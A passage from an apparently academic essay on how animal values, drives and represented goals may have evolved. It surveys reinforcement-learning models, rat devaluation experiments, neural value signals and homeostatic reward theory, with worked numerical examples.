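Spurrett's later argument that values could have evolved before beliefs concerns simple forms of each, *proto-desires* that rank actions and *proto-beliefs* that represent the world. In ordinary human action the two seem to need each other, since wanting a biscuit won't send anyone to the pantry without some belief about where the biscuits are, but this doesn't show that they evolved together. Food tins and tin openers are now used together too, yet a process for storing food in tins was patented more than forty years before there was a general-purpose tin opener.

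Spurrett bases his case on temporal-difference learning. The learner in the pond example has no *world model*, meaning a representation of which situations follow from which actions. It has only values, which it corrects using prediction errors, and learners like this can approach the best possible behaviour in some problems. Spurrett calls this "a kind of existence proof" that values can be useful without belief-like states.

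Spurrett is careful not to conclude too much from programs that learn chess in this way. Such a program usually receives the exact position of every piece, so it never has to work out from an image which piece is a bishop and which a pawn. An animal receives no such help. Most of these programs also have no body to control, a worry Spurrett answers by appealing to the final common path. Any animal with limbs that serve several purposes has to settle conflicts between movements, whether or not it models the world, and the circuits that settle them could have come to reflect reward. Nematode worms are consistent with this, since dopamine affects their movement although they apparently cannot learn from reward.

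A critic could say that the learner has beliefs, because it must recognise the rock to use the value stored for that situation. Spurrett replies that recognising something in front of one is not enough for a proto-belief, which should also be available when its cue is absent. The learner needs no such state. This reply seems right by Sterelny's own standard, which counts even the cockroach's escape response as too simple for belief.

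### A common scale for different rewards

An animal that has to choose between water and food presumably measures both in the same units. Spurrett thinks these units must be more abstract than calories or litres. Calories are a poor measure when the animal is short of water, and sometimes the scarce resource is time. The animal needs a measure of overall worth, which economists would call utility.

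Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover made a stronger claim in 1996, that orderly choice is possible only if the utility of all competing resources is on "a single, common dimension". Their evidence came from rats that chose between two levers. The rewards were a train of electrical pulses to the brain, which rats will work for, and a dose of sugar solution. Spurrett (2018) reports in *Affording Affordances* that the experimenters varied the length of the train and the size of the dose, and sometimes offered both rewards together on one lever. The rats switched levers according to what they would give up by staying, and they valued the combined reward at roughly the sum of its parts.

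Sums like this are hard to explain if the brain keeps sugar and stimulation on separate scales. But the rats' behaviour does not show where the adding takes place. Each reward might strengthen the tendency to press a lever, and the two effects might add up in that tendency without any separate representation of what the bundle is worth. Spurrett distinguishes two claims that discussions of a "common currency" tend to conflate: that a single scale describes the pattern of an animal's choices, and that a single scale plays a part in producing them. The egg-laying sea slug behaves as if it valued its eggs, but no value is involved. Spurrett therefore does not claim, as Shizgal and Conover do, that the brain must have a common scale. He needs only the weaker claim that such a scale can make choice more efficient.

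Recordings from monkeys offer more direct evidence. Eye movements are convenient to study because only six muscles move each eye, the brain lays out the possible targets as a map, and the eyes can jump to only one target at a time. In 1999 Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher rewarded monkeys with juice for looking at one target or another. They found that before the eyes moved, the activity of neurons for a given target varied with the gain the monkey could expect from looking there. Michael Dorris and Glimcher found a similar relation in 2004 when monkeys played a competitive game for water. In 2008 Jeffrey Klein, Robert Deaner and Platt found neurons of this kind whose activity reflected social rewards as well as drinks, as we would expect if the brain values different rewards on a common scale.

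A monkey also pays more attention to a target that earns it more juice, so these neurons might register importance rather than value. Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson tested this in 2012 with cues for penalties as well as rewards. A cue for a large penalty has low value but is very important to the monkey. The neurons fired more strongly to this cue than to a cue for a small penalty, although the monkeys tried to avoid the large penalty. William Newsome, Glimcher and several others disputed the result, partly because they doubted that the neurons were typical of those in the earlier studies.

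### The case against value signals

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv extend this doubt to the whole brain, arguing that it does not, by default, represent value on a common scale and use it to choose. Many researchers expect to find such a scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Hayden and Niv accept that neurons there change their activity with the value of what is on offer, but they argue that this does not show the neurons' function is to encode value, because value is correlated with attention, arousal and readiness to move. They add that people often choose by simple rules that never give an option an overall value, such as taking the cheaper of two products.

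On one proposal, animals learn directly which actions to take. Each action has a strength, and reward above the recent average strengthens the action that preceded it, while reward below the average weakens it. Suppose an animal can go to a pond, which always gives a reward of 10, or to some fruit, which always gives 8. An animal that learns values ends up with 10 and 8, while one that learns strengths goes to the pond more and more often, and the gap between its two strengths keeps growing. It would end up with much the same strengths if the rewards were 100 and 98, so the strengths determine what the animal does but are not estimates of how good anything is.

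The two kinds of learner choose differently when an animal meets familiar options in new combinations. Estimates of worth carry over to the new choice, whereas strengths reflect only how an option compared with its old rivals. In 2017, Tilmann Klein and colleagues had volunteers learn about options in pairs, then suddenly combined the options in new ways. The volunteers chose as if they had learned how good each option was relative to its former partner. This counts against a fixed common scale but not against values, since values can be relative. Spurrett had already predicted such distortions, because he expects the brain to encode values, like sensations, relative to a shifting baseline.

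Defenders of value signals can cite causal evidence. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while they chose between juices. Weak currents biased the choices as if they had raised the value of a particular offer, and strong currents made the choices more erratic. This is good evidence that activity in the region helps determine choice, but weaker evidence about what the activity encodes, since a current that drew the monkey's attention to one juice might produce a similar bias. The study also did not test choices between goods as different as water and safety.

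Spurrett's basic claim could hold even if Hayden and Niv are right about the common scale. He says that a *policy*, which in reinforcement learning is whatever links situations to actions, is "close enough to having preferences" if it ranks the available actions, and strengths do rank them. But strengths that reflect only old comparisons are a poor guide when a thirsty animal must choose for the first time between a distant pond and a nearby fruit tree, having met each only alongside other options. Efficient trade-offs of that kind were his main reason for expecting animals to have values.

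## Represented goals and means-end reasoning

An animal that has never had to choose between a distant pond and a nearby fruit tree can still choose well if it can work out what each option would lead to. In the simplest case, this means-end reasoning takes one step. For example, a rat wants sugar, knows that pressing a lever brings sugar, and so presses the lever.

### How a planner computes the value of an action

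Researchers in reinforcement learning call an agent of this kind *model-based*. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, divide its model into two parts. The *transition function* *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′. The *reward function* *R*(*s*′) gives a number for how good it is to be in *s*′. When the agent has to choose, it uses both to compute the value of each action:

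*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × [*R*(*s*′) + *V*(*s*′)]

The agent sums (Σ) the results for all the situations that might follow. *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best action available from *s*′. The agent computes it with the same formula, and it is zero where the journey ends. The agent works out *Q* afresh each time, whereas a cached value was learned from past rewards.

In 2006 Yael Niv, Daphna Joel and Peter Dayan imagined a rat in a maze where it has to turn left or right twice. Suppose the rat knows what lies at the end of each route, and that a feeder at the end of one route holds cheese only 80% of the time. With some invented numbers, its calculations look like this:

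| Turns | What the rat finds | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Cheese, 80% of the time | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Left, right | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Right, left | Water | 2 | 10 |
| Right, right | Carrots | 7 | 6 |

When the rat is hungry, the best outcome it can reach is worth 8 after a left turn and 7 after a right turn, so it turns left. When it is thirsty, the values are 2.4 and 10, so it turns right. It can switch on its first thirsty trip, provided it has learned how much water is worth to a thirsty rat. A rat with only cached values from its hungry trips would keep turning left until enough disappointing trips had lowered those values.

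Planning takes time and memory. A maze with ten junctions has 1,024 routes if each junction offers two turns, and more than a million if each offers four. Solway and Botvinick propose that the brain plans by assuming that reward has occurred and inferring which action would best explain it. If reward is 80% likely after a left turn and 70% likely after a right turn, and a rat starts with no preference, Bayes' rule gives the left turn a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. Repeating the inference with 53% as the starting probability strengthens the preference for the left turn.

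Some of the earliest evidence that rats know the layout of their surroundings came from mazes. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let rats run through a maze for several sessions without food at the exit. Once they had found food there, they immediately entered fewer blind alleys. The simple learning rule for cached values does not predict this sudden improvement, because a single reward raises only the value of the last step before it. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats three paths to food. When a barrier blocked the shortest path near its start, the rats tended to take the next shortest. When the barrier stood on a stretch that those two paths shared, they took the longest. A rat that tried its paths in order of past success would have tried the second-shortest path in both cases.

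### Dickinson's two criteria and how to test them

Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action, knowledge of the outcome and sensitivity to its current worth, match the two parts of the planner's model. In *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014) stress that the animal also has to combine the two kinds of information. Without combining them, it could know that the lever produces sucrose and that sucrose now disgusts it, but still press the lever.

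*Outcome devaluation* tests whether the current worth of the outcome affects the action. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that they did not have to work for. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe what followed. The rats had been pressing for sucrose pellets. One group was then injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after eating the pellets, while a comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets. When the rats could press the lever again but got nothing for it, the first group also pressed less than the comparison group.

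Rats that relied on cached values would show no such difference at the start of the test. Suppose the stored value of pressing is 7.5 at the end of training. The illness makes the pellets less attractive, but the rat is not pressing the lever at the time, so there is no prediction error for pressing and its value stays at 7.5. Both groups should therefore start by pressing equally often, then slow down at the same rate as they find that no pellets arrive. Withholding the pellets mattered because, if the lever had still delivered them, a rat with cached values could have learned from each press that the result was now unpleasant.

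The illness might have put the rats off the whole apparatus, so later experiments gave each rat two actions. Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then let them eat as much as they liked of one of the foods. In a test with no food available, the rats preferred the action that had earned the other food. A general loss of appetite or a dislike of the chamber would have affected both actions.

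Rats can also choose between short sequences of actions based on the current value of their outcomes. In 2009 Sean Ostlund and colleagues gave rats two levers. Pressing right and then left brought sucrose, and pressing left and then right brought polycose, another carbohydrate. Pressing the same lever twice brought nothing. After the rats had eaten their fill of one food, they tended to perform the sequence that led to the other. Both sequences contain the same two presses, so separate values for each lever could not explain this preference. But the rats may have treated each sequence as a single action, in which case they needed to know only one connection, between the whole sequence and its food.

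*Contingency degradation* tests the knowledge of what an action causes. One measure of how much an action matters to an outcome is

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome given the action) − *P*(outcome without the action)

If sucrose comes in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses a lever and never comes otherwise, Δ*P* is 0.05. If it then starts to come in 5% of the other seconds too, Δ*P* falls to 0 and the rat gains nothing by pressing. Balleine and Dickinson tested rats that pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for sucrose and the other for food pellets. They made one of the foods equally likely whether or not the rat performed the action that earned it. Griffiths and colleagues report that the rats reduced that action in particular. People also act less often as the contingency weakens, and they judge their action to be less of a cause.

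This is weaker evidence against cached values than devaluation is, because the rats keep acting and getting food while the arrangement changes. Suppose the lever earns sucrose, the chain earns pellets, and the rat likes both equally, but sucrose now also arrives free. The rat gets pellets and any free sucrose by pulling the chain, but pressing the lever gets it no more sucrose than waiting would. Cached values would gradually come to favour the chain too. The result therefore meets Dickinson's first criterion more convincingly when the same rats also pass a devaluation test.

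Brain damage can impair one of the two abilities while sparing the other. Griffiths and colleagues describe rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps turn motivation into movement. When an outcome lost its value, these rats changed their behavior less than normal rats did, but they remained sensitive to whether an action caused its outcome. So they apparently knew what their actions did but had trouble adjusting them to the outcome's value.

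Sterelny seems to accept Dickinson's distinction between goal-directed agents and creatures of habit, but he resists Dickinson's account of the rats. He suggests that they have fairly specific drives and learn responses that are sensitive to whether a given drive is present. Papineau agrees that the rats need not be reasoning. On his account, they have learned which outcome each response produces, so a rat might press a lever at the sound of a bell when hungry and pull a chain at the same sound when thirsty. He points out that the bell then has no fixed response, which makes the rat's representation of it decoupled by his test. Sterelny's specific drives require a similar link between response and outcome. For an aversion to sucrose to reduce lever pressing but not chain pulling, something in the rat has to connect the lever with sucrose in particular, and Dickinson's first criterion requires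 that connection.

### When actions become habits

With practice, rats can stop adjusting their behaviour when a reward loses its value. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after he devalued the reward, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The usual explanation is that the lever had come to trigger the response. The rat may still know what the lever produces, but that knowledge no longer guides its behaviour.

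A rat might also keep pressing because the devaluation failed, so experimenters often add a test in which the food returns. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) used this test after three days of pairing sucrose pellets with lithium chloride. If rats press as usual when no food comes but press less once the devalued food returns, the devaluation worked, which supports the habit explanation.

The kind of reward and the way the rat earns it may matter as well, though the evidence is less clear than it looks. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* compared three groups of rats:

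- Rats that worked for sucrose available at varying intervals pressed less after devaluation (17 rats with paired illness against 11 without, *P* = 0.026).
- Rats that earned sucrose mixed with ethanol after varying numbers of presses also pressed less (16 against 13, *P* = 0.039).
- Rats that worked for the same mixture at varying intervals showed no difference (17 against 13, *P* = 0.53).

When the experimenters compared the groups directly, neither the effect of the reward (*P* = 0.25) nor the effect of the schedule (*P* = 0.16) was statistically significant. So although the results look as if ethanol produces habits when rats earn it at intervals, a clear result in one group and none in another is not good evidence that the groups differ.

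Humans generally pass devaluation tests after moderate training, and an experimenter can devalue an outcome just by saying that it no longer counts. Very young children are an exception. Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Dickinson found in 2008 that older preschool children adjusted when a cartoon clip they had been working for became boring, but the youngest children, around two years old, did not.

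It is much less certain that overtraining turns human actions into habits. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that people who had pressed buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues found no overall effect of the amount of training in a preregistered study at four laboratories. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed people were, but this would need confirming.

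People may have habits that they can usually override. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise responses to symbols for several days, then changed some of the correct responses. The volunteers made the old responses when they had to answer very fast, but seldom when they had slightly more time. The experiment changed the correct responses and not the rewards, so it was not a devaluation test. But it suggests that the effect of overtraining is hard to find in people partly because they typically have time to think during an experiment.

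### Sterelny's five advantages

The experiments show that some animals use knowledge of outcomes, but not why evolution would have favoured that ability. Spurrett finds five advantages of preferences over drives in Sterelny's chapter on preferences. Preferences free an animal from immediate feeling, help it choose better among many behaviours, and let it cope with new needs. They also let it manage with fewer motivational states and compromise between motives, whereas with drives the strongest motive would win.

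Papineau, who counts the advantages slightly differently, doubts that they distinguish preferences from drives. For example, he doubts that preferences are free from feeling. He cites Damasio's patient Elliott and says that nobody would reread *Middlemarch* if the thought of it did not make them feel good. Cached values spread backwards from a reward, so they allow an animal to work for a reward that is still far off, just as represented goals do. Sterelny therefore could not fall back on this ability to distinguish preferences from drives.

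The claim about large repertoires depends on how the animal searches. If it imagines the consequences of every possible action, a larger repertoire makes planning harder, as in the maze with a million routes. A represented goal helps if the animal can use it to ignore most of its options, for example by considering only actions that lead to water. Incentive values can also narrow the options, and they require no search, but they do this only for actions whose values the animal already has.

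Spurrett notes that Sterelny says very little to support the claim about fewer motivational states. A simple count makes it more plausible. Suppose a maze has 100 junctions, two turns at each, and four kinds of food or drink at the exits. An animal that stores a separate value for every turn, once for hunger and once for thirst, needs 400 values. A planner needs to know where the 200 turns lead and what the four outcomes are worth in each state, 208 items in all. A third need adds 200 values for the first animal and four for the planner. The planner saves memory, but it has to calculate which turn is best each time it chooses.

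The philosopher Armin Schulz centres his account on this kind of efficiency. In 2011 he argued that beliefs and desires evolved because they make a mind more efficient, not because they make behaviour more flexible, since a large enough set of reflexes could be just as flexible. In *The benefits of rule following* (2013) he objects that Sterelny never makes clear how the benefits and drawbacks of drives compare with those of desires. On Schulz's account, an animal with drives reacts by reflex, while an animal with desires consults an explicit representation of what it ought to do. A rule such as "go to the nearest safe water" could replace a long list of links between situations and actions. He says this can be adaptive but need not be, and that whether mental representations make decisions easier depends on the case.

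Schulz's account supports Sterelny's claim about fewer motivational states, and perhaps also the one about large repertoires. It gives less support to the idea that preferences are a response to a changing world. It is also compatible with Spurrett's view, because a rule for choosing actions, such as "do whatever has the highest value", need not represent an outcome.

Compromise between motives does not require represented goals either, at least in simple cases. The rats that added the value of sugar to that of brain stimulation were responding to both motives, not just the stronger one. Spurrett objects that Sterelny gives little argument for the claim that conflicts between drives must be winner-takes-all.

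On new needs, Papineau replies that ordinary conditioning already gives animals new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value the landmark itself, and will learn other behaviour to reach it even if no food follows. This answers the claim that only preferences can be learned, but not quite the claim about needs that are new to a lineage, because the landmark gets its value from food, which the animal's ancestors already needed. A diabetic who feels well, for example, can take insulin because she knows what would happen if she didn't. An agent with only cached values would have to suffer the consequences first, and might not survive them. Of Sterelny's five advantages, responding to new needs seems the hardest to get without some representation of outcomes, although few other animals may be able to exploit it as fully as humans do.

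### Theories that start from goals

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, think that people usually start with a goal and look for actions that would achieve it. The planner in the maze instead imagines an action, works out where it leads, and only then evaluates the result. Starting from the goal takes less computation than following every action forward.

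On one account, a goal is a representation that links an outcome the agent cares about, a way of perceiving progress towards it, and a plan of action. An active goal must be concrete and have a clear end. Hunger does not qualify, because a hungry person can ignore it while doing something else. But it can lead the person to adopt the goal of making a sandwich, which ends when the sandwich is ready.

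On this theory, people value things differently before and after they commit to a goal. While choosing a goal, they weigh costs and benefits carefully. After committing, they care most about progress, and each bit of progress releases some dopamine and encourages them to continue. If progress stops for long enough, they try another plan or eventually give up the goal. This would explain why someone can put off a task for weeks and then find it bearable after starting. O'Reilly and colleagues support the distinction partly with everyday observations like this, so the theory needs more systematic tests.

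O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), shows how such a system might choose between needs. A simulated rat called Emery can approach meat, water, sugar or vegetables, and on each run it lacks two things, such as water and vitamins. The meat may be rotten and the vegetables bitter. Separate parts of the network represent the expected benefits, the drawbacks and the possible actions, and they influence one another until the network settles on a target, which it maintains while the rat approaches. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that real rats use it.

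There is some evidence that people hold on to their goals. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe experiments in which volunteers had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they had planned a route to one target, a disruption moved them closer to the other. Switching would have been quicker, but they typically kept to their original target. If they had been taking the most valuable action at each moment, they should have switched. They may also have been avoiding the effort of making a new plan, but even then an existing plan was guiding their actions.

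This kind of commitment is in tension with Sterelny's claim that represented goals help an animal to compromise. O'Reilly says that people pursuing a goal can develop tunnel vision and neglect other important needs. If he is right, most of the compromise has to happen while the agent is selecting its goal. That selection also requires values, and Molinaro and Collins suggest treating it like any other value-based decision. So even a theory that puts goals first needs valuation before the agent has a goal to pursue.

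In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that goals can also combine with one another. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured, and will then lengthen practice runs gradually. Goals combine with new knowledge too. If the runner learns that stretching prevents injuries, they will add stretching to their training, although the goal hasn't changed. An outcome-devaluation test depends on this kind of flexibility, because the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food.

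Combining behaviours is different from combining goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has one good route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then work out a new route.

The same problem can affect values. Suppose a path on the left forks, with one branch leading to a pond and the other to dry seeds, and an animal has time for only one. The pond is worth 10 when the animal is thirsty, and the seeds are worth 10 when it is hungry. A path on the right leads to juicy fruit, which is worth 8 for thirst and 8 for hunger. If the animal has been thirsty and hungry only at separate times, it will have stored a value of 10 for going left and 8 for going right in each state.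 The first time it is both, adding the stored values gives 20 for left and 16 for right, so it goes left and gets only 10. A planner that adds up what each outcome would provide goes right and gets 16. This example supports Sterelny's claim about compromise better than his own examples do. An animal with cached values can still learn the right choice, but only from trips made while it is both hungry and thirsty.

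Abel and Ho treat the reward function in reinforcement learning as one way of expressing a goal, rather than an alternative to one. It represents a preference for some ways of behaving over others. They report a theorem that some of these preferences can't be expressed when each reward depends only on the current situation. Suppose an animal must turn the same way at two junctions, and either direction will do. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and *c* and *d* the rewards for turning left and right at the second. Left-left must beat left-right, so *a* + *c* > *a* + *d*, and therefore *c* > *d*. But right-right must beat right-left, so *b* + *d* > *b* + *c*, and therefore *d* > *c*. No set of rewards can satisfy both conditions unless the animal remembers its first turn and the reward for the second can depend on it. The limit therefore applies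 to values attached to single steps, and richer representations of the situation can overcome it.

### Simulation and the same incentive values

Spurrett holds that an animal evaluates its simulations with the same sensitivity to incentives that it uses in live experience. The planner's formula fits this view, since *T* simulates the outcomes and *R* evaluates them. Spurrett calls means-end reasoning mainly a representational achievement, because the hard part is working out how the world would change if the agent acted. On this view, a goal is just an outcome to which *R* gives a high number.

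The formula does not show that the values used in planning are the same ones that cues and actions have, and some experiments suggest that they are not. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which this sequence earned a sucrose solution, they injected eight rats with lithium chloride immediately and the other eight six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again after being ill. Balleine and colleagues conclude that two incentive processes were at work, with actions close to the reward depending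 on values that cues acquire by predicting it, and earlier actions depending on how valuable the animal found the outcome when consuming it.

Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, similarly distinguish the value of a goal from the reinforcement that ties a response to a stimulus and produces habits. They trace a goal's value to the emotional response an animal has when it consumes the outcome. Griffiths and colleagues cite work by Joshua Jones and colleagues suggesting that an animal needs the orbitofrontal cortex when it has to infer a value from what it knows, but not when it can use a value stored from past experience.

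Spurrett could accept all this and say that he meant only a general sensitivity to reward, which might have several parts. Hunger, for instance, affects both how strongly a cue attracts an animal and how much the animal values a meal. That version of his claim is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to think that an animal with values for cues and actions needs only a simulator to plan. It might also need a way to value outcomes that are not present.

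Spurrett also agrees with Sterelny that means-end reasoning is probably rare outside humans and incomplete even in humans. They may well be right about long plans. But rats can connect a lever with its food and act on the food's current value, so they appear capable of at least one-step means-end reasoning, even though neither philosopher regards them as much of a planner.

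## One need with several satisfiers

Spurrett argues that even if an animal's signals of need were perfect, a fixed response to each signal would often not be good enough. The animal could register exactly how far its water, energy and temperature were from their set points and still have several ways to supply what its body lacked.

A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Shivering uses energy, huddling works only if others are nearby, and moving takes time and may expose the animal to predators. The best choice depends on facts about the surroundings that even a perfectly accurate signal of body temperature does not contain.

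The options also differ in effort, risk and side benefits. For example, nearly all food contains some water, so eating also makes a hungry animal a little less thirsty. Spurrett points out that choosing would be hard even with complete information, just as chess is hard although both players can see the whole board. Animals usually have far less information, which gives some of them a reason to try different options and adjust to the results.

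Cue-bound control could handle a few common situations if the cues were more specific. An animal might huddle when it is cold and has company, and walk towards a sunny patch when it is cold and alone. Spurrett accepts that simple pairings of needs and responses are sometimes satisfactory. But the number of situations doubles with each further yes-or-no fact that matters, so eight such facts give 256 situations. An animal that weighs the advantages and drawbacks of each option doesn't need a separate rule for every combination.

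Fixed responses work less well in the converse case, where one satisfier meets several needs. Suppose thirst sends an animal to whatever provides the most water, and hunger sends it to whatever provides the most energy. If a pond has the most water and some seeds have the most energy, the animal will never choose juicy fruit, even if the fruit is a close second in both. This is true whichever drive has priority, because neither selects the fruit.

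### Reward as a fall in distance

An animal could recognise the fruit as the best option if it had a single measure of how badly off it was overall. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a measure. They treat the state of the body as a point on a map with one axis for each regulated variable, such as water or energy. The set points together mark another point on the map, and drive is the distance between the two:

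*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the current levels of two variables, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their set points. The formula raises the size of each deviation to the power *n*, adds the results and takes the *m*-th root. It gives straight-line distance when *m* and *n* are both 2. The 2014 paper gives both values as 1 for this case, but that setting just adds the sizes of the deviations. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, an earlier paper by Keramati and Gutkin, has the correct setting.

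The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the distance:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

This revives Hull's idea that reward reduces drive, but it tracks each need separately before combining them. Keramati and Gutkin recommend making *n* greater than *m*, and *m* greater than 1. With these values, an animal below the set point finds a larger portion more rewarding than a smaller one, and finds the same portion more rewarding when its need is greater. It also prefers a guaranteed return to a gamble with the same average.

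One need also reduces the reward for satisfying another. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, a drink that removes a water deficit of 6 has a reward of 36 for an animal that lacks only water, but about 23 for one that is also 4 units short of energy. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, which is some evidence for this kind of interference.

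Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that earns as much of this reward as possible keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts later rewards. Suppose the distance starts at *D*₀ and then passes through *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on until it reaches zero. The rewards are *D*₀ − *D*₁, *D*₁ − *D*₂ and so on. With a discount factor γ, they add up to

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

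The animal cannot change *D*₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping the later distances small. Suppose it starts at a distance of 52 and can reach the set points in two steps, passing through a distance of either 5 or 36. If γ is 0.9, it earns 51.5 by going through 5 and 48.4 by going through 36. Without discounting, it would earn 52 either way and have no reason to reduce the distance sooner.

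An animal cannot wait until a meal is digested to learn from it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate how the meal will affect its body, and computes its reward from this estimate. In support, they cite an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouths of some birds and straight into the stomachs of others. Only the birds that could taste the water learned to peck the yellow key. But the birds stopped working for water once they had received enough in total, whether through the mouth or directly into the stomach. Miller and Kessen's rats did learn to work for milk delivered to the stomach, so taste cannot be the only source of reward.

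Estimates also let an animal act before a need arises, which a perfect signal of its present condition would not. In 1980 J. G. Mansfield and C. L. Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature became smaller. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, a learner acquires the same response because warming early reduces its total deviation from normal temperature over the following hours.

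### Pond, fruit and seeds

The simplest version of the formula for a worked example has *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, so that the distance is the sum of the squared deviations. One need then has no effect on the reward for satisfying another, but the other patterns remain. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and 6 units short of water. Its distance from the set points is 4² + 6², or 52, and it has three options:

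| Option | What it provides | Distance afterwards | Reduction | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 6 water | 4² + 0² = 16 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| Fruit | 4 water, 3 energy | 1² + 2² = 5 | 47 | 5 | 42 |
| Seeds | 4 energy | 0² + 6² = 36 | 16 | 2 | 14 |

The fruit is the best choice, although it provides less water than the pond and less energy than the seeds. An animal that follows the rule "thirst first, so drink" goes to the pond and gains 26 instead of 42. If it then eats the seeds, it gains 40 in all, which is nearly as good as the fruit alone. So the rule does little harm if the animal has time for both trips, but more harm if it has time for only one.

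Keramati and Gutkin's theory does not itself include the effort and danger of reaching water. Its formula could include the energy an animal spends on a walk as a change in the animal's body, but a predator at the pond is not a departure from a set point. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system. An animal that compares danger with thirst needs another way to put them on a common scale.

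Now suppose the animal has recently eaten, so that its energy is at the set point but it still lacks 6 units of water. If surplus energy counts as a deviation, the values become:

| Option | Distance afterwards | Reduction | Cost | Net gain now | Net gain when also hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 0² + 0² = 0 | 36 | 10 | 26 | 26 |
| Fruit | 3² + 2² = 13 | 23 | 5 | 18 | 42 |
| Seeds | 4² + 6² = 52 | −16 | 2 | −18 | 14 |

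An animal that relies on values it stored while hungry and thirsty still chooses the fruit, even though the pond is now better. If only the seeds were available, it would eat them and end up worse off. The thirst-first rule happens to give the right choice here.

Incentive values can change with need in ways that would not help the animal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that when the body's condition changes, habits may scale all their stored values by the ratio of the new distance to the old one. Here the ratio is 36/52, or about 0.69, so the fruit's value becomes 29, the pond's 18 and the seeds' 10. The animal still prefers the fruit, because multiplying every value by the same number does not change their order. The method is accurate only when all the deviations change in the same proportion.

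Adjusting for each need separately would be better. When the animal was hungry, water accounted for 32 of the fruit's reduction of 47, and energy for the other 15. If eating removes the attraction of energy, the fruit is worth 32 − 5 = 27 and the seeds are worth −2. The animal now avoids the seeds but narrowly prefers the fruit to the pond, because it treats surplus energy as worthless rather than harmful. If surplus energy is harmless, perhaps because the animal can store it as fat, 27 is the correct value and the fruit is the right choice. So the case against values that respond to each need is weaker than the case against values that ignore the change.

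Keramati and Gutkin propose a way to test whether animals treat a surplus as harmful. On their theory, a very large portion can have negative value for an animal that is only slightly hungry, whereas theories that multiply portion size by the strength of the need imply that value keeps rising with portion size.

An animal could also learn separate values for every bodily state. Keramati and Gutkin say this would work in theory but be practically impossible because there are so many combinations. Ten levels of each of four needs, for example, give 10,000 bodily states. A planner avoids this by calculating each option's current value from how much closer it would bring the body to its ideal state. But the planner has to know what a food would do for its body now, which it may have to learn by eating some.

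### Value as distance to goals

*Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, extends this approach from bodily needs to goals in general. They argue that reinforcement learning theory usually assumes the environment supplies rewards as numbers, like points in a video game, whereas in nature an animal only perceives things, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out what they are worth. They propose that people do this by tracking how far they are from a set of desired states and valuing something according to how much closer it brings them. These states include set points for hunger and thirst, as well as goals such as financial stability or professional status.

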